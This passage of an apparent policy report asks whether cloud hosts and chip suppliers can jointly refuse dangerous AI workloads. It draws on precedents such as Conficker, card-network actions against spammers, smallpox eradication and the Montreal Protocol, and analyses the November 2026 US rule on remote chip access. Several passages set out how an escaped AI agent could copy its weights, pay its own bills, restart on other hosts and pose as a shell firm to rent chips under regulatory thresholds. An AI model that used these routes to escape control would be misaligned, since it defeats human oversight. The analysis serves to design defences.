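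The firms were also poor at judging risk, treating customers from suspicious and unsuspicious backgrounds much alike. When the customer offered extra money to avoid the rule, far fewer firms asked for certified documents. *Global Shell Games*, the report on the first round, found that telling firms about the rule made them no more likely to obey it, even when the email mentioned penalties. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found an exception in tax havens, where firms did respond to a mention of international law. Possible terrorists got fewer replies and fewer offers of anonymous companies, but the firms that did reply to them were less likely to ask for documents or refuse.

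### AI services that undress people

"Nudification" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without that person's consent. They are the only case here in which the unwanted activity is itself an AI workload. The workload is small, since this kind of image generator can run on a single graphics card. In 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an early app, withdrew it within days after it became famous, but copies kept circulating.

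Many companies have rules against such services but still serve them. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a 2025 study by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, examined 85 of the websites. Their source code suggests that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. Google's sign-in button appeared on 53. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase or other firms, directly or through an intermediary. The study does not establish whose chips generate the images. A site and its model can have different hosts, so Amazon could drop a site without stopping the model.

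In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen sites that use AI to make fake nude images of real people. By June 2025, his office counted ten that had gone offline or closed to Californians. That month, Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised similar apps on Facebook and Instagram. MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornographic videos, closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on ended its service and it lost its data. A single supplier's refusal can therefore be enough to close a site when the operator has no backup.

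Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten of the most popular nudification sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Five of the ten still used Cloudflare, and six still let users sign in with Google. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for eleven such tools since 10 September, after filing its own lawsuit.

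When a deepfake tool closes, others compete for its users. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, describes advertisements on X that used the names of defunct tools to attract people searching for them. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (August 2026) found that a few linked groups of operators ran many of the sites, sharing hosting and branding and arranging their companies across countries in ways that help them evade enforcement. Some sites, and most of the Telegram bots that do the same job, accept Telegram Stars, a digital currency that people buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, so customers' payments avoid the checks of ordinary card companies.

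Most of the operators could still use mainstream firms, so they had no need to look for a holdout. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well operators escape a refusal, and stronger evidence that gatekeepers often fail to apply their own rules. ISD's finding that the infrastructure is highly concentrated suggests that a few firms could disrupt the operators much more than they have so far.

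Governments had more leverage over Grok, xAI's chatbot. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it after users had it make sexual images of real people. Both countries restored access within weeks, once xAI had promised safeguards. The blocks restricted local access but did not stop the computers running Grok, which stayed available elsewhere. The pressure worked because xAI is a large, well-known company that wants users in those countries, unlike most nudification sites.

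From 2 December 2026, the European Union prohibits AI systems that make such images or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition is an addition to the AI Act, so it does not directly oblige a host to refuse these systems. But it makes it much easier for a host to judge that a customer's service is illegal, which matters for the host's liability under the Digital Services Act.

### What the refused activities lost

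The table sets out what each refusal achieved. It leaves out the shell-company experiment, which measured gatekeepers and not an activity that moved.

| Case | Who refused | Size of the drop | Time to recovery | Cost of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, 2021 | One country | 38% of the world total | About 6 months | Lost income, shipping machines or hiding them |
| McColo, 2008 | Two network companies | About 60% of spam | 3 to 4 months | New control servers |
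| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | About a dozen firms | 100% for two weeks, then about 50% | More than 2 months | Half its users, its own host and protection software |
| Tax havens, from 2009 | Governments in pairs | No significant return of money | None needed | Opening an account elsewhere |
| Nudification sites, 2024–26 | Some firms, courts and governments | None visible in top sites' traffic | None needed | New names, advertisements and payment methods |

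Displacement was incomplete. Most of the casual members of Kiwi Farms never returned, China's share of world mining is much smaller than before the ban, and most tax evaders did not move because the treaties posed too little threat to them. Worldwide mining fell 38% after the Chinese ban and recovered steadily over six months, so the ban prevented about five weeks' worth of mining. The McColo shutdown prevented a similar amount of spam, measured in weeks of normal volume.

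A five-week delay could help a great deal against an AI system that exploits a particular software flaw, because engineers could repair the flaw in that time. If a group needs to run one copy undisturbed for a few days, the delay helps only if police or the host's engineers find the group before it restarts. An AI system that has already copied its weights to a second host would be delayed less than the spammers, whose control servers were nearly all with one company.

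## Cases in which coordinated refusal held

China's mining ban and the McColo shutdown had short-lived effects because others still accepted the miners and the spammers. Four other campaigns targeted a computer worm, the shops behind spam, a disease and a family of industrial gases. In these, nearly everyone whose help was needed cooperated, and the unwanted activity shrank for years or ended.

### A worm and its addresses

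Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. It began infecting Windows machines in November 2008. A year later, between five and thirteen million computers carried it, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. The worm's author needed a way to send orders to these computers without using a fixed address, which defenders could block. So every day each computer worked out the same list of 250 random-looking web addresses and tried them all. The author could work out the list too, register one address and leave orders there. Defenders therefore had to take every address on each day's list before the author could use one.

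Security researchers had already tried registering a botnet's next addresses before its operators could. The Srizbi botnet lost its control servers when McColo went offline, and the firm FireEye registered the addresses Srizbi would contact next. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the criminals regained control. The effort against Conficker nearly failed the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that in January 2009 one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense to cover the two versions of the worm then in circulation.

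Each web address ending, such as .com, has a single registry that lists every address under it. Three companies ran the five endings that the first version of Conficker used. Microsoft asked one of them, NeuStar, for help, and NeuStar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's address system, to waive its per-address fee. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. In early February, registries, researchers and the FBI met in Atlanta and set up what became the Conficker Working Group. Its members worried about China, whose ending the second version used, but the Chinese registry soon agreed to help and took over addresses that other people already owned.

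The author responded within weeks with a new version, released in late February, that generated 50,000 addresses a day under about 110 endings, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to recruit the registries of more than a hundred countries before the new addresses came into use on 1 April. ICANN sent each registry a list of its own addresses to block and an explanation of the threat. One registry complained that ICANN was threatening it, and Piscitello reports that some would not block anything without a court order. The Rendon Group found that the vast majority cooperated in the end.

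In March the group missed only two addresses, or three by another count in the same study, mostly through human error in preparing the lists, but nearly a million computers still received the new version. The lists for the two older versions came to about 15,500 addresses that month, so three misses are an error rate of 0.02%. That is less than 1/400 of the 8.7% that Findley and colleagues measured among sellers of shell companies. Even at 0.02%, the group had only about a 5% chance of getting through the month without a miss.

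Sources disagree about how well the defenders blocked the larger lists. The Rendon Group writes that on 1 April they blocked every address. But in *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009), only 32% of national registries said that they had blocked the names, while 46% had set up monitoring. Some of the others may have had nothing to block, since Ritchie (2009) reports that Conficker targeted only half of the registries at a meeting that week. In the slides *Conficker Sinkhole*, Zeigast, a member of the Internet Systems Consortium, which helped to run the defence, credits the effort with "some success" but adds that anything less than 100% is a failure.

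A single missed address mattered less with the larger lists. Each computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so one missed address would have let the author reach about 1% of these computers in a day. But the computers could also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching 1% might have been enough to spread an update. In April the author used these direct connections to install spam software and fake antivirus programs, which blocking the addresses could not prevent.

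The older versions, which could not do this, remained on millions of computers, and the group kept their addresses out of the author's hands. By the time of the study, nobody had used those computers for a large attack. The group members The Rendon Group interviewed considered this their main success and the failure to clean the infected machines their main failure. The evidence is limited because the fifteen interviewees were judging their own work and also reviewed the draft. Several of them thought a determined author would have found a gap, and publicity may have frightened this one off.

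Nobody could punish a registry that refused. One member recalled that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Fee waivers reduced the cost of helping, but registries still spent staff time checking whether addresses on the lists belonged to harmless websites. By the end of 2009, some national registries had said they would stop blocking the larger lists. Members most often said they would have advised themselves a year earlier to prepare for a longer fight. One member suggested that another criminal network, Zeus, had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker.

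### Closing the spammers' bank accounts

Most spam advertises something for sale, so it pays only if the seller can collect customers' money. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) starts from the same team's finding, published a year earlier, that three banks handled card payments for the websites behind more than 95% of the spam emails they had studied.

A seller can replace a web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank account can take weeks, because few banks accept such risky customers. Those that do commonly withhold 10% of the seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller with $2 million in monthly sales could therefore lose $1.2 million when a bank closes its account.

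The pressure on the banks came from the card networks. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. A company could order something from a website selling fakes of its products and see which bank took the payment. It then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which told the bank to deal with the account. A bank that ignored the order faced fines and eventually the loss of its right to offer card payments to any business. This gave dozens of banks in many countries a reason to refuse the same customers, although their own laws might have allowed them to continue.

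To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues completed 429 purchases over two years from 25 pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, whose payments went through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. The table shows what happened to their purchases from a seller after one of its accounts fell out of use.

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Pharmacy accounts with a complaint (32) | Software accounts with a complaint (16) |
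|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints against pharmacies mostly made them change banks. They were no more likely to stop selling than pharmacies and software sellers whose accounts had ended without a complaint, though they probably lost the money that the old bank held back. Counterfeit software sellers did much worse. In November 2011, one large software maker began to complain about every seller, and it pursued each new account they opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers did not want them. Participants in Russian-language forums wrote that the trade was finished. The sample is small, but these posts and the sellers' own announcements support the finding.

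Two software sellers escaped by removing that company's products from their shops while still selling counterfeits of other companies' products. Pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, disguised payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics, or telephoned new customers to weed out investigators. Some asked for a photograph of the customer's identity card, which drove real customers away. One advertiser complained that only about a tenth of his orders still went through. McCoy (2016) reported that payment firms serving these sellers had built systems to detect test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

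In the counterfeit software trade, refusal thus held across many banks for at least several months. This required two card networks willing to fine their members and a complainant willing to pursue every seller, but it did not require the banks to agree on anything or care about counterfeits.

### Smallpox

Economists often use disease eradication as an example of a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox was in some ways an easy target. According to an account by the Center for Global Development, it passed directly between people and had no animal host. Its distinctive rash made it easy to diagnose, survivors gained lifelong immunity, and patients were usually too ill to move about when they became infectious.

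The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Soviet proposal in 1959 to eradicate smallpox by vaccinating 80% of the people in affected countries within four or five years. The effort lacked money and made slow progress, so WHO began a more intensive campaign in 1967, when about thirty countries still had regular outbreaks.

Eradicating smallpox did not require vaccinating everyone, because the disease dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Health workers also found a cheaper method than mass vaccination. In eastern Nigeria in 1966, a team short of vaccine searched for patients, isolated them and vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreak ended although most people nearby remained unvaccinated. In parts of Asia, mass vaccination alone failed to stop smallpox even where it reached more than 80% of the population. In India the campaign eventually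 sent more than 100,000 workers from house to house looking for cases. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, asks why eradicating smallpox was difficult. In theory, no country should have tried to free ride, because each one that ended smallpox at home protected its own people. But some countries lacked the money or staff to do this, so success depended on help from others. Barrett argues that free riding should not have been a problem in funding that help either, since the worldwide benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs. Yet raising the money was hard, which Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes partly to free riding among the rich countries that WHO asked to contribute. Eradication depended on the weakest link, but its funding depended on the sum of contributions, which leaves more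 room for free riding.

The smallpox eradication campaign that began in 1967 cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two thirds. Most of the outside help came from the United States and the Soviet Union, which gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over two decades. This cost the United States little compared with the roughly $150 million it spent in 1968 alone on vaccination and border checks to keep smallpox out. The campaign had no sanctions against uncooperative governments. Ethiopia did not begin its programme until 1971, which helped delay eradication in the Horn of Africa. The only leak after the last natural case came from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, where the virus infected and killed a photographer in 1978.

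The comparison between smallpox eradication and computing suggests that careful hosts might do better to pay for a poorer competitor's checks than to improve their own. If 300 small hosts each needed $200,000 a year to screen customers, the total would be $60 million, a tiny sum for the hyperscalers. But this would help only the hosts that want to refuse and can't afford to. A host that sells its services to ransomware gangs has no motive to screen them out. The smallpox campaign didn't face this problem, because nobody in it had a business that depended on the disease.

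### The Montreal Protocol

Some countries did have a motive to stay out of the effort to protect the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. If most countries gave up CFCs, the others would get the same protection and could keep using the cheap gases or make them for export.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this partly through trade restrictions. From 1990 its members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell to them. The treaty also provided for a ban on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Non-members that met the same limits could be exempted, so the restrictions penalized continued use of the gases rather than refusal to sign.

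Suppose a country saves an amount c by staying out of an agreement and loses an amount t in trade with each member. With n members, it gains by staying out only if c is larger than t × n. With invented figures of $40 million for c and $1 million for t, the country should stay out if there are 39 members and join if there are 41. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries. The tax havens in Elsayyad and Konrad's model face the opposite incentive, because the last haven earns the most.

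A ban on trade with non-members puts little pressure on them if only a few small countries have joined. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol therefore agreed that it would take effect only once at least eleven countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting gases, had ratified it. This was easier to achieve because a few rich countries used most of the gases and a small number of companies made them. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. An American government study found that the benefits to the United States, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times the costs.

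The Montreal Protocol's trade limits were not enough to bring in China and India, which had large populations and few refrigerators. Both held back until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Developing countries also had ten more years to meet the limits on those chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

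Producers and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the treaty. In the 1990s smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, and Russia kept producing them for several years after its deadline. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although all countries were supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there inspected factories. The illegal producers had evaded their government for years, but instruments across the Pacific detected the gas in the air. The extra emissions also did far less harm than one missed address could have done to Conficker's defenders, because the ozone layer depends on the total amount released and can recover from a small excess.

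### How AI workloads compare

The four campaigns are famous partly because they worked, so they make joint refusal look more successful than it generally is. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* cites a 2003 paper by Barrett, which notes that most attempts to eradicate a disease had failed and that only smallpox had been eradicated by then. The cattle disease rinderpest has since become the second success. Attempts to end malaria, yellow fever and yaws all failed. The campaign against polio began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, which it has missed by more than two decades. In 2003, a few states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination because of rumours about the vaccine, and the virus spread from there to about twenty countries.

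The Montreal Protocol is just as unusual among environmental treaties. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, by contrast, set no trade limits on countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The defence that held against older versions of the Conficker botnet had earlier failed after two weeks against another botnet, Srizbi. The question is therefore which conditions set the successes apart and whether AI workloads meet them.

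| Campaign | How participants recognised the target | Could new gatekeepers appear? | Did the target adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | A list of exact addresses, worked out in advance | No, each ending has one registry | Yes, within weeks |
| Spammers' payments | Test purchases | Only with a card network's permission | Yes, within months |
| Smallpox | A distinctive rash | No | No |
| CFCs | Chemical tests and air measurements | Yes, but a factory takes time to build | A little, through smuggling |
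| Unwanted AI workload | Mostly complaints, after the harm | Yes, anyone with enough chips can become a host | Probably, and perhaps quickly |

The biggest difference from these cases is that a forbidden AI system is harder to recognize. Conficker's defenders could calculate months ahead which addresses the infected computers would try, and the list was the same for everyone. A host has no such list for an AI system, because a group that wants to run copies can use any name and any host. In some cases, an investigator could make a test purchase from a fraud or nudification service, find out which host's machines respond, and complain to that host, much as the software maker traced its counterfeiters' banks. But this works only if the service sells to strangers. A system that copies itself and pays its own bills doesn't sell access to itself, and a group that uses its copies to attack hospitals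 need not sell access to them.

Hosts outnumber the gatekeepers in most of these cases. At least 157 companies rent out GPUs on their own networks, compared with the 30 banks that McCoy and colleagues found in use and the three companies that ran the domain endings Conficker first used. The response to Conficker shows that more than a hundred gatekeepers can act together at short notice, but also that a group that large tires quickly. The registries were a closed group, because nobody could open another .com registry to serve the worm's author, whereas new hosts can open.

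Refusing also cost little in these cases, or somebody else paid for it. A registry that blocked a randomly generated domain name lost almost nothing, since no customer wanted it. A host that refuses a workload gives up rent, about $16 million a year for a hundred copies. A host's mistakes would also do more harm. The Conficker group wrongly shut down a few real websites and restored them quickly, but a host that acted on every software alarm would mostly cut off harmless customers.

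Nearly everyone wanted smallpox gone, and no domain registry gained from the Conficker worm, but support for refusing an AI system would depend on the kind of system. Rival governments might both refuse one that ignores all human orders, as the United States and the Soviet Union both fought smallpox during the Cold War, though they have no such common interest in stopping a gang that attacks only one of them. The Montreal Protocol suggests that cooperation may be possible even then, because its trade limits and payments won over governments that did not share its founders' priorities. A similar arrangement for computing would need members who together control something that outsiders badly want.

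Smallpox was the only one of the four targets that could not respond to the campaign against it, and the only one that disappeared completely. The worm's author changed the program within about two weeks of the group's public announcement, and sellers of fake drugs changed banks and product names within months. The defenders still had some time to meet, telephone registries or file complaints. An AI agent with accounts at several hosts could start again elsewhere within hours of a refusal, before most hosts had read a warning. Joint refusal would then depend on arrangements the hosts had made beforehand. The registries and banks had no such arrangements when their campaigns began.

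## Reaching many hosts through a few suppliers

Hosts would not have to agree with one another beforehand if a supplier they all need required them to refuse unwanted customers as a condition of sale. About 339 companies advertise the H100 chip, but only Nvidia designs it and only TSMC of Taiwan makes it. A supply like this, with few providers and many dependent hosts, is called a chokepoint. If each gatekeeper independently accepts 1% of unwanted customers by mistake, the chance that all 339 hosts refuse a given unwanted customer is about 3%, while the chance that three suppliers all refuse is about 97%.

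But a chip supplier knows even less about a workload than a host does. Nvidia may never learn who uses a server it sells. A supplier can refuse to sell to a host but can't block a particular workload, so control has to be indirect. The supplier, or a government with power over it, tells hosts which customers to turn away and cuts off hosts that don't comply. The United States has done this on a large scale since November 2026, though its direct aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy, rather than to stop dangerous AI systems.

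### Renting what could not be shipped

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in Southeast Asia then increasingly rented computing to Chinese customers. A company in Hangzhou could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, run its models on them and receive the results over the internet without any chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, had advised that cloud computing was a service outside its rules. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of such chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether that included renting access to them.

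Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advised BIS against a blanket ban on Chinese customers' access to controlled chips through the cloud. They expected a ban to push those customers towards less regulated countries and spur China to develop its own chips. They preferred know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the largest customers and refusal only of companies on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

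In January 2025 the Biden administration took a broader approach with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, with caps for many of them and exemptions for close allies, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, according to its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the renting of chips abroad kept growing. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad supplied about 24% of China's AI computing in 2026 and smuggled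 chips about 22%.

In January 2026 BIS made control of remote users a condition of a licence for the first time in this series of rules. The licences were for exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which BIS had decided to consider case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to describe the buyer's customer checks and to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. These conditions apply only to buyers who need such a licence, and a host in Malaysia that had bought its chips freely did not need one.

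### Who needs a licence

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to supply a foreign data centre with advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows that the centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak rate of calculation adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. The rule covers access by companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An article in National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into chips.

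| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

American export law still applies to many goods after their sale, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the rule reaches foreign hosts. For example, a hypothetical host in Malaysia owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 to a Chinese company. Those 700 chips total 11.1 million TPP, so section 744.24 does not apply. If the Malaysian branch of another Chinese company rents 100 more, the total rises to 12.7 million and the host needs a licence, although neither rental alone would require one. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the chips, so the firm holding them needs permission even if it had no part in importing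 them.

Moving the second customer to another of the host's buildings would not avoid the threshold if the two sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. The rule would still apply if the host knowingly used a Singaporean firm as an intermediary for the Chinese company, because it covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with them.

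If suppliers need a licence only when they know about a prohibited use, they have a reason not to ask. BIS therefore expects a supplier to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer has owners or controllers in the listed countries. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. "Knowing your customer becomes a condition of access to the hardware," the Singaporean law professor Liu Han-Wei told CNA in *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*.

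Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or stop. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier reports it to BIS. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems but also build advanced AI models, so a host relying on the exemption has to know which of the two a customer is using the computing for.

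A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

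### What the rule does to a holdout

Under this rule, unlike in the tax-haven model, a host does not automatically gain when others refuse. A host in Johor that keeps its Chinese customers without a licence may charge them more, but it risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its next generation of chips. Governments face a similar choice if Washington carries out its warning, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits made staying out expensive.

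The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator from Dubai, cancelled a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier and gave up its deposit. Mint's source says Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. Some operators in the region had already written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if American rules changed. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company with about $2.5 billion of hardware, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

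These responses are early, and how long they last will depend on enforcement. BIS had eight export-control officers at embassies worldwide in 2025 and expects to have twenty by the end of 2026. In December 2025 one of these officers visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers and saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones, according to an American indictment that is still before the courts. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million of servers to China. People in the industry told Mint that some small hosts with only Chinese customers may now find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to stop serving those customers.

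The rule's main limit as a remedy for the weakest-link problem is that it targets customers by where they have their headquarters and how much computing they get. Apart from the recommender exemption, what they run doesn't matter. A criminal group with a shell company in Panama could rent all 2,000 of the Malaysian host's chips without triggering section 744.24, and so could an AI agent that had escaped its developer and was posing as a Brazilian software firm. Both would face an ownership check, which might deter some such customers, but the rule doesn't require the host to refuse them.

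A host can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese or Russian customers without a licence under section 744.24. At nine chips each, those could run 84 copies of a system with 670 billion weights. Ten unconnected hosts could together run about 840 copies, and since separate copies need not exchange results, it is hard to see how those hosts would count as linked. But training a model on 757 H100s would take about one year to reach 10²⁵ operations and about ten to reach 10²⁶, by Heim and Egan's figures for the chip. The slower pace that Heim and colleagues assumed would nearly double both times. The threshold therefore suits its purpose of slowing China's development of advanced models.

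The rule's largest gap is inside the United States. It doesn't cover renting a chip in Texas to a Chinese company, because the chip has not left the country. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes this loophole but calls it unlikely that American hyperscalers will risk serving Chinese rivals. If that is right, only those companies' choice to refuse will keep their Chinese rivals from renting the chips.

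The rule could even make it easier for other unwanted customers to find a host. Hosts in Southeast Asia built much of their capacity for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and may have to cut prices to fill it. The rule would allow them to replace those companies with a gang that has a European shell company.

### Authority, costs and reactions

The bureau's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, whereas selling computing time is a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 Act to remote access through cloud services. The bill had bipartisan support but had not become law when the rule came out. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority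 for every part of the rule. The 90-day deadline may have the weakest legal basis, because the text does not specify which prohibition a host would break by continuing after it.

BIS answers part of this doubt by claiming that the law already covered renting. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as having always covered chips exported for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. A regulator that already had the power might still want Congress to confirm it, but the bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone should have known. No court has ruled on the question. In mid-November the consultancy Capital Economics expected Congress to include further limits on remote access in the annual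 defence bill in December, which would settle much of the argument.

The rule mainly hurts countries that did not write it. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (close to $100 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and that shares in two Malaysian companies that depend on the boom fell by almost a fifth on 17 November. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says he expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links, because lenders won't commit money until they know when the chips will arrive. He says research institutes and national AI projects are also affected, since they want to own their chips. Firms that rent from American cloud companies will be less affected. The rule therefore favours American hosts over new national ones, which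 reduces the number of independent gatekeepers.

Singapore and Malaysia have cooperated. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but can help American officials carry out checks. He also said it will act against firms that use the country to evade the controls. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply.

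China called the rule economic coercion and a breach of its trade truce with Washington, and warned of countermeasures. It could retaliate by restricting mineral exports, since it makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban a year later. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said action remained possible. Chip makers also depend on a few suppliers, so a government that cuts off a rival's chips may lose the materials it needs to make them.

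### Certifying countries instead of policing hosts

The American rule relies on one government's list of foreign companies, whereas *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version that many countries would run together. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual firms to national regulators. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting inputs such as AI chips to them. The model comes partly from aviation, where an international body audits how well governments supervise their airlines.

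If Malaysia had to make hosts check customers' identities and promptly suspend dangerous customers to keep its certificate, one careless host in Johor could endanger every Malaysian exporter. The Malaysian government would then have a reason to find that host, and it has police, inspectors and courts, which a foreign chip supplier does not. The penalty also grows as more countries join, as under the Montreal Protocol, provided that enough large economies join at the start.

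Findley and colleagues found that firms' behaviour changed little after governments tightened the international rule on shell companies. Certification based on statutes would have the same weakness, because it would not measure how hosts behave. Auditors would have to pose as customers that hosts should refuse and count how many hosts accepted them, in Virginia as well as in Johor. It is also doubtful that any organisation could withdraw a certificate from the United States or China, because the penalties depend on their markets and chips. The proposal covers civilian AI, so it would not apply to states' military systems.

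In 2023 Heim and Egan suggested a smaller step, a common KYC standard for the largest customers, starting with places that have many data centres, such as the European Union, Britain, Japan and Singapore. They accepted that the threat of withholding chips might persuade some countries to join, but thought the standard would work better if countries joined willingly, because American hosts might otherwise move foreign data centres into companies beyond the reach of American law. Their threshold applied to training runs, so like the November rule it would miss a gang running a hundred copies of an AI system. But a common format for identity records would make it easier to match accounts across hosts, which no single country's rule can do.

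### Controls inside the chip

Every measure so far depends on people reporting honestly what they do with a chip. Engineers have proposed building some of the checks into the chip itself, and the simplest is a check of its location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the round trip means the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key so that another machine couldn't reply for it. This check would have exposed the dummy servers in the warehouse, but it does nothing about renting, because a rented chip stays where it should be.

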